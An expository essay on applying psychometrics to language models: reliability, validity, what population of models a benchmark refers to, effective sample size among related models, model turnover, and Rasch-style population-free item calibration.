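# Valid measurement of language models without a fixed population of models

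## What does a population do in a measurement?

Psychometrics is the science of measuring attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as mathematical ability, extraversion or depression. Its methods were developed for testing people. A test developer writes questions, tries them on a sample of the people the test is for, and uses the answers to assess each question before scoring anyone. Computer scientists have long used such questions to test programs. In *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) trace the practice back to a 1964 program that solved parts of intelligence tests. Today the test-takers are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting one word or piece of a word at a time. People often read the results as measurements of "reasoning" or "intelligence". But there is no agreement on which population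 these models are a sample of, and developers replace the models faster than anyone can sample them. Whether a measurement of language models can be valid without a fixed population is an open problem, and its difficulty depends on what role the population plays in measurement.

A construct is the attribute that the developers of a test want to measure, such as reasoning ability. An item is a single question or task, and a score is a number that summarises the answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, describes the raw material of every evaluation as a "response matrix", a table with one row for each system under test, one column for each item, and a mark in each cell for how the system did. For MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, the lab's table has 48 rows and 12,257 columns. A row can also represent a model combined with other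 software. When a model has to repair real software, it works inside a scaffold, a surrounding program that handles search, tools and recovery from errors, so the ability estimated from that row belongs partly to the scaffold.

### Reliability

A test-taker who sits two versions of the same test on one day will usually get two slightly different scores. Reliability is the consistency of scores over such repetitions. In classical test theory, an observed score X is the sum of a true score T and an error E. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define the true score as the average score one would expect over endless repetitions of the procedure. They reject the idea, which the name suggests, that it is the exact amount of the attribute a person has. The investigator decides what counts as a repetition. For a language model, it could be the same prompt run again,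 the same question reworded or a fresh set of questions, and each choice counts different sources of variation as error.

Errors in this theory are unrelated to true scores, so the two variances add up to the variance of the observed scores. The reliability coefficient is the share that the true scores contribute:

reliability = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

Suppose the error variance of a test is 4. In a broad group of test-takers whose true scores have a variance of 36, reliability is 36/40, or 0.90, which most test publishers would consider good. In a narrower group with a true-score variance of 4, the same test has a reliability of 4/8, or 0.50. The items are the same, and the typical error in a single score (the standard error of measurement, here the square root of 4) is 2 points in both groups. Reliability drops because true scores in the narrower group are so close together that an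 error of 2 points will often change the order of test-takers.

This is why Lewis (2018) speaks of reliability only for a given test and a given population of people. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published jointly by AERA, APA and NCME, likewise say that reliability coefficients tend to be small when test takers differ little in what the test measures, while standard errors depend less on who took the test. Standard errors still depend on the population to some extent, since they usually vary along the score scale and a source of error such as an unfamiliar question format can affect one population more than another. Because reliability depends on the population, a benchmark (a standard set of items for testing AI systems) may look very reliable when researchers try it on everything from small free models to the best commercial ones, yet be nearly useless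 for ranking the top five.

### Two conceptions of validity

A test can produce reliable scores and still measure the wrong thing. In 1927 the American psychologist Truman Kelley described the problem of validity as whether a test really measures what it purports to measure. According to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, this view prevailed throughout the first half of the twentieth century. Psychometricians have since developed it in two different directions.

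The *Standards* (AERA, APA and NCME) give the dominant account of validity, defining it as "the degree to which evidence and theory support" an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. They therefore call the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. A mathematics test may be a sound basis for placing pupils in next year's course but a poor one for judging their teachers, and evidence that supports the first use does not justify the second. Shepard (2016) defends including both interpretation and use in the concept of validity, arguing that developers design a test with a use in mind and that validation should establish whether the test is adequate for that use.

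Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) locates validity in the meaning of the scores, which depend on the persons responding and the context as well as on the items. Researchers therefore have to keep testing whether that meaning holds across population groups. Messick says it can fail because the test leaves out important parts of the construct or because unrelated influences affect the scores. For example, readers who already know a reading passage well can get invalidly high scores. Data contamination, where a language model has trained on text that included the test items, is an almost exact counterpart. Michael Kane, another psychometrician, gave the approach a working procedure, which is to write out the inferences from answers to score, from score to conclusion and from conclusion to decision, then look for the weakest one.

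*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that earlier accounts of validity had neglected the basic question of whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. It defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the test's outcomes. A thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. The definition leaves out evidence, meaning and use, though anyone who wants to know whether the conditions hold still needs evidence.

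The two conceptions can lead to different conclusions about the same score. Suppose a benchmark predicts very well which models will make good coding assistants. That evidence may well support using its scores to choose an assistant. Under the causal definition, however, it doesn't show that the benchmark measures anything, because the prediction could rest on a mix of unrelated skills. The causal standard is also hard to meet in practice. Psychologists proposed in 1974 that people have a working memory distinct from short-term memory, and evidence that the two are connected but separate was still accumulating in 1999.

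Borsboom's version doesn't quite escape populations, even though neither of its conditions mentions one. The second condition is about variation, and in most psychometric models the variation is between test-takers. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), an earlier article by the same three authors, argued that in such models the causal relation does not hold at the level of the individual, and that making a causal claim about one person requires modeling the processes inside that person. If differences between members of a group cause the scores, then the group matters to the claim.

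### Four jobs

A population has four uses in a measurement. Developers use its answers to calibrate the items, that is, to estimate their properties. Its average and spread usually fix the zero and the unit of the scale. It provides norms, which show where a test-taker stands among others. It also marks out how far the results generalise. A framework could drop one of these uses and keep the rest, though writers on language models tend to treat "the population" as a single requirement.

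Calibration and scale are easiest to see in the factor model, the usual model for questionnaires:

X = α + λξ + ε

Here X is the answer to one item, say agreement on a scale from 1 to 5, and ξ is the trait behind it. The intercept α is the expected answer when the trait is at zero. The factor loading λ is the covariance of answer and trait divided by the variance of the trait, which is how many points the answer rises for each unit of the trait. The residual ε is everything else. Because ξ can't be observed, developers infer λ from how answers to different items vary together across a sample, so they can't estimate it for an item that always gets the same answer. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times and had to drop 18 items because GPT-4 answered them the same way every time (*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled,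 AI-specific Tests instead*, position paper, 2025, revised May 2026).

Nor do the answers determine where zero lies or how large a unit is. Take any numbers m and s, with s above zero, and measure the trait on a new scale ξ* = (ξ − m)/s. The model becomes

X = (α + λm) + (λs)ξ* + ε

which predicts exactly the same answers with a different intercept and a different loading. Somebody has to choose, and the customary choice is to give the trait a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in the population. A score of 1 then means "one standard deviation above the average of these people". It has no meaning apart from them.

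For items that a test-taker gets either right or wrong, psychometricians turn to item response theory, a family of models for the probability of success. The version with two item parameters goes back to Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*. Without a scaling constant that he included for convenience, it is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The test-taker's ability is θ. The item's difficulty b is the ability at which the chance of success is 50%, and its discrimination a determines how steeply that chance rises near b. When b = 0, a test-taker with θ = 1 succeeds 73% of the time if a = 1 and 88% of the time if a = 2.

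Birnbaum's model depends on a population in two ways, even though he assumed no particular distribution of ability. First, his curve gives the probability of success for a randomly selected examinee of a given ability, which presupposes a group to select from. Second, someone has to estimate a and b from test-takers' answers, and the precision of the estimates for a single item depends on how many test-takers there are and how widely their abilities vary. To show that items differ in discrimination, Birnbaum could cite the answers of 3,805 examinees on tests of 30 to 70 items. The MMLU-Pro table has thousands of items but only 48 test-takers.

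The scale is as arbitrary here as in the factor model, because stretching or shifting θ and b together and adjusting a to match changes no probability. If developers use a group of models to set the scale, every ability and item parameter depends on that group. Suppose they calibrate an item on one group, setting the group's mean ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, and find a = 1 and b = 1. An average member of the group solves the item 27% of the time. Later they calibrate it again on a stronger and more uniform group, whose mean is 1.5 on the old scale with a standard deviation of 0.5. If they set this group's mean to 0 and standard deviation to 1, they get b = −1 and a = 0.5. The item is now rated as easy instead of hard, with half the discrimination, although each model has the same chance of solving it as before.

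Birnbaum noticed a deeper freedom as well. For any one item, the shape of the curve is a matter of definition: choose any rising curve, and it simply fixes what the ability numbers mean. Only when a second item comes in does the model say something that data could contradict. (Georg Rasch, a Danish statistician, gave all items the same discrimination and claimed that one could then compare their difficulties independently of who had taken the test.)

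Norms are the most familiar of the four jobs and probably the easiest to give up. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) lists several ways to report a score, including standing relative to a group of test-takers and performance against standards set by subject experts. A driving examiner, for example, does not need to know the candidate's percentile. When developers publish a model's results on the American bar exam or the SAT next to the distribution of human scores, they are borrowing norms from a population the model does not belong to. That comparison does not affect whether the model answered the questions correctly.

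### How far a result reaches

The remaining job is to bound the results, and here the formal tool is measurement invariance. William Meredith, an American psychometrician, defined it in 1993. In the notation that Sühr and colleagues use, scores X on a test of the trait ξ are invariant with respect to a group g if

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every value of the score, the trait and the group, where F is the cumulative distribution of the scores. Put in words, test-takers with equal ability have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. The groups may differ in average ability as much as they like. What the definition forbids is that group membership should tell you anything more about the score once you know the ability. When a single item breaks the rule, so that equally able members of two groups succeed on it at different rates, psychometricians speak of differential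 item functioning.

Researchers usually check invariance by estimating the factor model in both groups and comparing the parameters. Weaker forms of invariance may require, for example, equal loadings but not equal intercepts. The GPT-4 experiment made this comparison between 470 people and 100 runs of GPT-4. One item, meant to reflect open-mindedness, asks whether the respondent is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. Its standardised loading on that trait was 0.60 for people and 0.25 for GPT-4. Squaring the loadings gives the share of the item's variance that the trait explains, which is 36% for people and about 6% for GPT-4. Sühr and colleagues conclude that the item cannot measure the personality of language models.

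The conclusion may well be right, but the two percentages support it less strongly than they seem to. Standardised loadings shrink when the trait varies less, for the same reason that reliability fell from 0.90 to 0.50 above. Runs of one model at one setting could be more alike than 470 people, in which case an item that worked identically in both groups would still show a lower figure for GPT-4. A smaller spread would not, however, change the item's loading on conscientiousness from 0.04 to −0.21, as happened here. Sühr and colleagues treated GPT-4's repeated answers as a population because treating models as individuals would have required a representative sample of models. They admit that this choice is disputable.

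Invariance can fail between language models, too. MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a plain average over all questions weights law almost six times as heavily as chemistry. Further training on legal material raises a model's score, but Sühr and colleagues find it absurd to say that it also raises the model's general intelligence. If it doesn't, the models before and after this training have equal general intelligence but different expected scores, and the benchmark is not an invariant measure of general intelligence. Such cases are not unusual, since developers train their models further on many kinds of material, mostly without publishing what it was.

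### The problem as Sühr and colleagues pose it

In a list of research directions, Sühr and colleagues ask what the unit of measurement should be (a model, or a distribution of its answers) and what a representative sample of models would look like. They then briefly suggest that models change so fast and vary so much that it might be difficult to define a population or a representative sample in any meaningful way. In that case, they write, a science of evaluation needs new frameworks that "retain validity without the need for defining a specific population of LLMs". They do not claim that a population is impossible to define, and they do not propose such a framework. They add that leaked test items, and developers who tune their models to popular benchmarks, would also distort any conventional instrument unless its makers explicitly control for these effects.

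The population of models is the set of language models to which a measurement is supposed to apply and from which the tested models are supposed to be sampled. A scale is population-free if its units, its item difficulties and the meaning of its scores do not depend on which models took the test. Sühr and colleagues ask for validity without a defined population of models. A population-free scale would be one way to get it, but perhaps not the only one, since some uses of test results need no scale of ability.

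For some purposes, a dependable ranking of models may be enough without measurement. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, has argued that benchmarks drive progress in machine learning because they rank models dependably. There is good evidence that they do. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image-recognition benchmarks from scratch, the accuracy figures changed but the order of the models largely held. Sühr and colleagues accept this but argue that it does not go far enough, because the stable rankings hold among models with the same training data, and a ranking does not show how large a difference is or what it is a difference in. That seems right for anyone who wants to know how much more capable this year's models are than last year's. A ranking is probably enough for someone who only has to pick the best of five models for a job.

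For the more ambitious purposes, a framework without a fixed population needs other ways to do the four jobs, and some are harder to replace than others. Performance standards can replace norms. The unit could come from something other than the spread of a group, provided there is a good reason for the choice. Calibration needs either answers from test-takers or another source of information about the items. Sühr and colleagues stress that language models have an advantage over people here, because researchers can intervene on them. They can reorder the answer options and put the same question to the same model with no memory of the first attempt, or train several models on the test task until all are equally prepared for it. Such experiments bear directly on Borsboom's second condition, that the attribute should cause the scores.

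Without a fixed population, the hardest thing to establish is which models the results apply to. Unlike the scale's zero point, this can't be settled by convention, because it depends on whether an item works the same way in different kinds of model. Meredith's condition has to hold for every group to which anyone wants to apply the test, and for language models those groups include models that nobody has trained yet.

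## What would the population of language models be?

Before researchers can check whether an item works the same way in different groups of test-takers, they have to decide what counts as one test-taker. This is rarely a question with people, but a language model is a file of numbers that can run on thousands of computers at once. It can answer the same question differently each time, and its answers change when someone adds instructions, a search tool or more time to reason. Sühr and colleagues see no consensus on the proper unit and warn against choosing one ad hoc, because the choice partly determines the population.

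### What counts as one test-taker

Most benchmarks treat each model as one individual. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) did the same with personality. They first assessed five questionnaires on the "Big Five" personality traits and found that the items had to be reworded to suit language models. They then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores, and four of the five traits correlated so highly (0.92 or more) that they were practically one trait.

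A questionnaire can't do much to tell individuals apart if they barely differ. But this result comes from 244 particular models. Zierahn and colleagues also compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions. They found that the further training moved scores toward socially desirable traits. Some of the uniformity may therefore come from how developers currently do this training. If so, a sample with a different mix of models could have varied more.

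Sühr and colleagues instead treated one model, GPT-4, as a population and its 100 runs as the members. This was the experiment described earlier, in which the item about inventiveness failed to carry over from people. The experimenters control how much the members vary. They set the temperature, which governs how randomly a model picks its next word, to 1.0. Near zero, the runs would have been almost identical, leaving little variance to analyse. Each run's earlier answers also stayed in its context, so they could influence later ones. Some of the same researchers had previously created variation by giving the model personas or by setting its first answer at random, and they found no invariance with people there either, which strengthens the negative result. One model can therefore yield several populations, depending on how the experimenter makes it vary.

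Treating a model as a distribution of answers is partly justified, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models each received three items twice with identical prompts, and the two answers matched in only 70.5% of the valid pairs. Averages were much steadier, with a correlation of 0.915 between the models' average answers to 35 items that appeared in two questionnaires. An average over many answers can therefore describe a model fairly well, although a single answer is weak evidence about it.

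The two views are compatible as long as researchers keep track of which one each conclusion depends on. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes the unit of observation, a single response, from the unit of analysis, the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 300 items 30 times to each of 25 models, for a total of 225,000 answers, but the sample size for a claim about how models differ is still at most 25. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that counting repeated runs as independent participants makes confidence intervals too narrow.

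Every test of a language model includes a prompt, and often a set of tools and a limit on how long the model may reason. *HealMed* (2026), a medical evaluation in several languages, counted Qwen3-32B as two models, one with its "thinking" mode on and one with it off. These choices can change scores greatly. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) starts from a score of 80.8% on a software repair benchmark and applies nine downgrades, such as removing tools, to reach 9.9%. This is only an illustration, since several steps also swap in an older model and most of the values are interpolated. Few papers report enough detail for readers to identify the configuration tested. Of the full-text papers on models that can reason at length, 21.2% state whether extended reasoning was on.

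For claims about capability, the configured system seems the most defensible unit, because it is what produces the answers. Choosing this unit makes the population much larger. With three reasoning limits, tools on or off, and five prompts, one model becomes 30 closely related systems.

Philosophers have run into a similar problem when asking what, if anything, could have a mind when a language model is in use. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to a conversation, not to the abstract model. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses a service that switches between a standard and a reasoning model within one conversation. Testers can set aside the question of minds, but if they test such a service, different models may answer different items, in which case the row of results belongs to no single model.

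### Which models belong

Researchers rarely name the population they are studying, but many of their conclusions imply a very wide one. Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 papers that tested language models on applied tasks such as medicine, law and coding. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. Supporting such conclusions by sampling would require a list of the population's members and a known chance of selecting each.

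The simplest candidate population is every released model. Much of the list already exists for open models, which anyone can download. Hugging Face (2026), a website where developers share models of all kinds, reported more than two million public models in 2025. A researcher could add the commercial models and draw a random sample, but it would consist largely of obscure variants. Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research show 151,448 models derived from Qwen, a Chinese model series, with 180 to 210 more added each day in the first seven months of 2026.

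It is also unclear which entries are different models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) describes an IBM model with 146 descendants on the site. Of the 18 that derive from it directly, five were trained further and 13 are quantizations, copies that store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Counting every copy lets whoever uploads the most files shape the population, but excluding copies requires a rule for how different two models must be to count separately.

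Weighting models by use would give obscure variants little weight. This population suits a regulator who wants to know what the public is exposed to. A representative sample would select models in proportion to their use, which requires usage figures from every large provider. Download counts are a poor substitute, because one download may serve a single hobbyist or a million customers, and people use commercial models without downloading them. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), models at least two rounds of modification away from the original account for 7% of downloads, which is only a rough indication of their use. Usage weights also go out of date quickly. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) tracks commercial model versions on OpenRouter, a platform that gives customers access to many developers' models. The typical version had only 2.5% of its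 peak share left when its developer issued the final notice of retirement, a median of 11 months after release.

Many evaluations cover only the frontier, meaning the most capable models available. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) selected 28 models to represent it and described the list as a snapshot. This population is small enough to test in full, which removes the sampling problem. But 28 test-takers are very few for estimating item properties, and the reliability example showed that reliability falls when test-takers have similar abilities. The definition is also circular, because deciding which models are at the frontier requires some measure of capability.

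The last candidate is every model that could be trained. People probably have this population in mind when they hope that a scale will still work next year. Nobody can list its members. Statisticians sometimes treat the cases they have as draws from a larger hypothetical population, but they need a plausible account of how those cases were drawn. Developers choose architectures and training data by copying what worked, not at random, and some tune their models to the benchmarks in question. A researcher could get a random sample from a small part of this population by training many models with randomly varied data and size, but this would be prohibitively expensive at the scale of commercial models.

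There may also be more than one population. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) points out that factor analysis assumes the same loadings for every member of a population, and proposes using mixture models to find subpopulations with different loadings. Sühr and colleagues suggest that specialised models, such as those for writing code, could form separate classes. But finding such classes from data requires many independent test-takers, and leaderboards contain far fewer of these than entries.

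### How many independent models are there?

Sühr and colleagues mention a Hugging Face leaderboard of about 4,500 models, many of them built on very few base models. Models with the same base share most of what they learned, so they tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Survey statisticians have a formula for the same problem, which arises when they interview several people from one household.

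Suppose n models fall into families of m. Scores have variance σ², two scores from the same family correlate at ρ, and different families are independent. Each model then has a covariance of ρσ² with each of its m − 1 relatives, so the variance of the average score is

Var(average) = (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With independent models it would be σ²/n. The effective sample size is the number of independent models that would give an equally precise average:

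n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 4,500 models come in families of 100, with a correlation of 0.9 within families, the effective sample size is 4,500 / (1 + 99 × 0.9), or about 50. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the average is 1.4 points, compared with 0.15 for 4,500 independent models. Doubling every family to 200 members, for a total of 9,000 models, still gives an effective sample size of about 50, while adding one model from a new family adds a full independent case. With a correlation of 0.5, the original 4,500 models would have an effective sample size of 89.

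These figures are assumptions, and real families differ greatly in size, but the direction of the effect is well supported. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models agree when both are wrong. The rate was higher for models with the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. It reached 97% for two of Meta's Llama models, one of which can also process images and builds on a relative of the other. More accurate models also shared more errors, which makes a sample of frontier models less independent. The 244 models in the personality study come to about five per family. If the correlation of 0.9 applied there, they would provide about as much information as 53 independent models.

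Even models from different families make correlated errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. Treating the panel as one family of nine gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would have fewer than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, effective votes.

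Kohli's result shows that choosing models from different companies does not guarantee independence, but it does not establish that the world contains two and a half independent language models. The correlation is calculated across items, and some of it could arise because certain items are hard for every model, which a difficulty parameter is supposed to capture. Kohli controlled for difficulty and found that it explained little of the panel's shortfall, but the control measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed, and an item can be easy for people and hard for models.

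To correct for dependence, a researcher has to know which models are related, but developers often don't disclose this, and there is no settled measure of relatedness. One method, PhyloLM, infers ancestry from behaviour. It treats prompts as genes and the first four characters of each continuation as variants of the gene, then calculates a genetic distance between models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared PhyloLM with another measure of diversity on 30 models and found that the two ranked pairs of models differently.

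Related models are still useful for comparisons, because whatever two models share cancels out. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of 4.5 points when the scores have a correlation of 0.9, and 14.1 points when the models are unrelated. A base model and its further-trained version are therefore a good pair for studying what the training did, but a poor one for learning about models in general. *A validity-guided workflow* recommends that researchers with very few independent groups of models treat their results as descriptions of the models tested.

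### How quickly the members change

A population of people changes too, but a test developer can usually finish a calibration before the population has changed much. There is little time to calibrate a test on commercial language models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* reports a median service life of 16 months across 141 dated versions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, with a range from 10 months at Google to 18 at OpenAI. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), OpenAI scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, o1 and three other models for shutdown on the same day, 23 October 2026. Anthropic retired all its Claude 3 models between October 2025 and April 2026, on 60 to 114 days' notice. Once a model is retired, researchers can't give it new items unless the developer has published its weights.

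New models also come out during studies. The preregistered plan for *Framing the Narrative* (2026) listed six open models and allowed for additions if relevant ones came out. The study eventually collected data from nine open models and three commercial ones. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) finds that the later a model came out, the sooner its use in research peaked and faded.

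Published research nevertheless tests models well behind the best available. For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor compared the main model, usually the most capable one tested, with the best model available at the time of testing. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and assigns 150 to GPT-5, released in August 2025. The median gap was 10.45 points, and it grew by 4.07 points a year. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 10.45 points is about nine months of progress. In the first quarter of 2026, the most common main model was still GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

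The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Only 18.4% of the full-text papers state when testing took place. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. When they assumed a full year instead, the median gap fell to 3.83 points. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, the median was 3.52 points, or about three months. Time explains only part of the gap, since many researchers tested a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family was already available. The index was also calibrated on about 165 models, so this measure of how fast the population changes depends on a sample from that population.

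Release dates avoid that dependence. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analysed 11,628 records of medical research, of which 5,775 named a model that could be dated. The average age of the newest model in a study rose from 1.33 quarters (four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026. Some of this rise is automatic, because a discontinued model gets one quarter older every quarter. By moving to newer models, researchers offset 56% of the ageing that would otherwise have occurred. Randomised trials, the most rigorous studies in the collection, were especially far behind, and 62% of those with a datable model had tested a discontinued model family. Trials of models still in development showed no extra lag, although there were only 22 of them. The choice of model seems to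 explain more of the lag than the time a trial takes.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. In *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used item response theory to estimate the ability of successive versions of GPT-3.5 on a safety benchmark. The estimate was 0.99 for the June 2023 version and 0.02 for the November 2023 version. Assuming a discrimination of 1, the November version would have had about a 27% chance of success on an item where the June version had a 50% chance.

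For measurement, these versions count as two test-takers. OpenAI dated them separately, so a careful researcher could have told them apart. But 32% of the medical studies that named a model did not give a version or other detail sufficient to identify the system, and neither did half of the randomised trials. Anyone who pooled results for "GPT-3.5" from 2023 could have treated two quite different systems as one member of the population.

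## Can item difficulty be estimated independently of who was tested?

If an item's difficulty did not depend on who took the test, it would matter much less that nobody can list the population of language models or sample it before it changes. Rasch believed this was possible, and in *On Specific Objectivity* (1977) he traces the idea to 1951, when the Danish Ministry of Social Affairs wanted to know how reading ability had developed in 125 young people who had struggled to read at school. They had taken many reading tests over the years, but with harder texts as they improved, so nobody could compare one year's errors directly with the next year's. Benchmark developers create the same problem when they replace a test that has become too easy for the best models.

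In January 1952 about 500 pupils each read two or three of the texts. Rasch found that their errors on neighbouring texts were roughly proportional. If one pupil made twice as many errors on the second text as on the first, other pupils tended to do so too. He therefore modelled the expected number of errors as the pupil's weakness multiplied by the text's difficulty. In 1959 he explained a version of this model to the economist Ragnar Frisch, who kept exclaiming that the term for the person had dropped out of one of the formulas. A few days later Rasch realised why this mattered and began to look for other models with the same property.

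### How ability cancels

For items that a test-taker gets either right or wrong, the American psychometrician Benjamin Wright, in *Sample-free Test Calibration and Person Measurement*, a talk from 1967, states the model in terms of odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and in Rasch's model they equal the test-taker's ability multiplied by the item's easiness. Taking logarithms turns the product into a difference:

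ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

This is Birnbaum's curve with a discrimination of 1 for every item. Now take two items, i and j, and suppose that solving one does not change the chance of solving the other. Write Oᵢ and Oⱼ for a test-taker's odds on them. The chance of solving only i is Oᵢ / ((1 + Oᵢ)(1 + Oⱼ)), and the chance of solving only j is the same expression with Oⱼ on top. Among test-takers who solve exactly one of the two, the denominators cancel:

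P(i solved, given exactly one solved) = Oᵢ / (Oᵢ + Oⱼ) = exp(θ − bᵢ) / (exp(θ − bᵢ) + exp(θ − bⱼ))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(θ − bᵢ) removes θ altogether:

P(i solved, given exactly one solved) = 1 / (1 + exp(bᵢ − bⱼ))

When a test-taker solves exactly one of two items with difficulties 0 and 1, the probability that it is the easier one is 0.73, whatever the test-taker's ability θ. Someone with θ = 0 solves the easier item 50% of the time and the harder one 27% of the time, so the probability of solving only the easier item is 0.366 and the probability of solving only the harder one is 0.134. For someone with θ = 3, these probabilities are 0.114 and 0.042. In both cases, the first probability is 73% of their sum.

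To compare two items, a researcher can count how many test-takers solved only the first and how many solved only the second. The logarithm of the ratio of these counts estimates the difference in difficulty, and on average it is the same for a weak group as for a strong one. Test-takers can be compared in the same way. When two of them attempt the same item and exactly one succeeds, the item's difficulty cancels, so the probability that it was one rather than the other depends only on their abilities. Rasch wrote that his approach, "when applicable", "does rule out populations from the comparison of individuals".

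Rasch called such comparisons "specifically objective". They are objective because the result depends only on the two things compared and how they performed, and specific because this holds only within a stated "frame of reference", meaning a particular class of test-takers, a particular class of items and a set of possible outcomes. Wright thought no other model for right-or-wrong answers allowed such comparisons. The statistician Tutz has since shown that researchers can separate ability from difficulty in a much wider class of models, though not by this kind of cancellation.

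### Wright's law students

Wright tried the method on the answers of 976 new law students to 48 reading questions from the Law School Admission Test. He calibrated the test once on the 325 students with the lowest scores, none above 23, and once on the 303 with the highest, none below 33. Each calibration produced a table for converting test scores into abilities. The two tables were almost identical, and both covered every score from 1 to 47, whereas tables based on percentiles would not have overlapped. Wright mentioned a slight systematic difference between his tables, which he said disappears when the items are chosen to fit the model.

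The match between the two tables is weaker evidence than it looks, because in Rasch's model the conversion table depends on the list of 48 difficulties but not on which item has which difficulty. The tables could still have matched if ten items had been hard for the weaker students and easy for the stronger ones, and ten others the reverse.

Wright's second demonstration is more convincing. He split the test into its 24 easiest and 24 hardest items and estimated each student's ability separately from each half. Students averaged 17.2 correct answers on the easy half and 10.4 on the hard half, but their ability estimates averaged 0.46 and 0.40. He then divided the difference between each student's two estimates by the error expected from such short tests. If the two estimates differed only by error, these ratios should have had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They had a mean of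 0.003 and a standard deviation of 1.014.

However, the 976 test-takers were all beginning law students answering one kind of question. Their scores varied widely, but they may not have differed much in how they had learned to read. The equivalent for language models would be a group of large and small models that one company had trained in the same way.

### Items that change places

The cancellation depends on every item having the same discrimination. Suppose that item 1 has a = 1 and b = 0, while item 2 has a = 2 and b = 1. The log-odds of success are θ on the first and 2(θ − 1) on the second. Among test-takers who solve exactly one of them, the log-odds that it was item 1 are

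θ − 2(θ − 1) = 2 − θ

Among models that solve exactly one of the two items, the share that solve item 1 still depends on ability, falling from 88% at θ = 0 to 50% at θ = 2 and 12% at θ = 4. Item 1 is easier than item 2 for models with θ below 2 and harder for those above. A researcher applying Rasch's method would therefore conclude that item 2 was two units harder than item 1 if the models tested had θ = 0, but two units easier if they had θ = 4.

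If Birnbaum's model is true, an item's parameters a and b are the same for every group. But b is only the ability at which the chance of success is 50%, so when two items' curves cross, the item with the higher b is not harder for everyone. *Child development with the D-score* therefore includes curves that do not cross among its five requirements for invariant measurement. Rasch's model meets all five, as do the Guttman and Mokken families of models, but those two only put items and test-takers in order, while Rasch's also has a constant unit.

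Wright called discrimination "fatal to objectivity" once it becomes a parameter of the final model. He knew that real items differ in discrimination, as the law school items did, and wanted test developers to select items whose discrimination was similar enough. Whether enough such items exist is an empirical question, and data from language models tend to be inconsistent with equal discrimination.

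### True parameters and estimates

Estimates of an item's difficulty can differ between two groups even when its true difficulty is the same in both, because each estimate comes from a limited number of test-takers. If 100 test-takers solve exactly one of two items, 73 the first and 27 the second, the estimated difference in difficulty is 0.99, with a standard error of 0.23. If only ten test-takers solve exactly one, and they split 7 to 3, the estimate is 0.85, with a standard error of 0.69.

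Test-takers who solve both items, or neither, contribute nothing to this comparison. For items with difficulties of 0 and 1, half of all test-takers with θ = 0 solve exactly one. At θ = 3 about 16% do, and at θ = 6 fewer than 1%. Getting 100 informative cases would take about 200 test-takers at θ = 0 and 11,000 at θ = 6. The choice of test-takers therefore greatly affects precision, even when it doesn't affect the expected result. Even if a benchmark fits Rasch's model perfectly, it can't in practice be calibrated on the best models once they have nearly saturated it.

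Estimating an item's difficulty precisely takes a large sample in any case. In *The Assessment Revolution that has passed England by*, Panayides, Robinson and Tymms cite a 1982 calculation of how many people are needed for a standard error of 0.05. Rasch's model needs about 2,500, a model that adds discrimination needs 7,500, and one that also allows for guessing needs 67,000. With thousands of language models on a leaderboard but perhaps only dozens of independent ones, researchers are far short of even 2,500.

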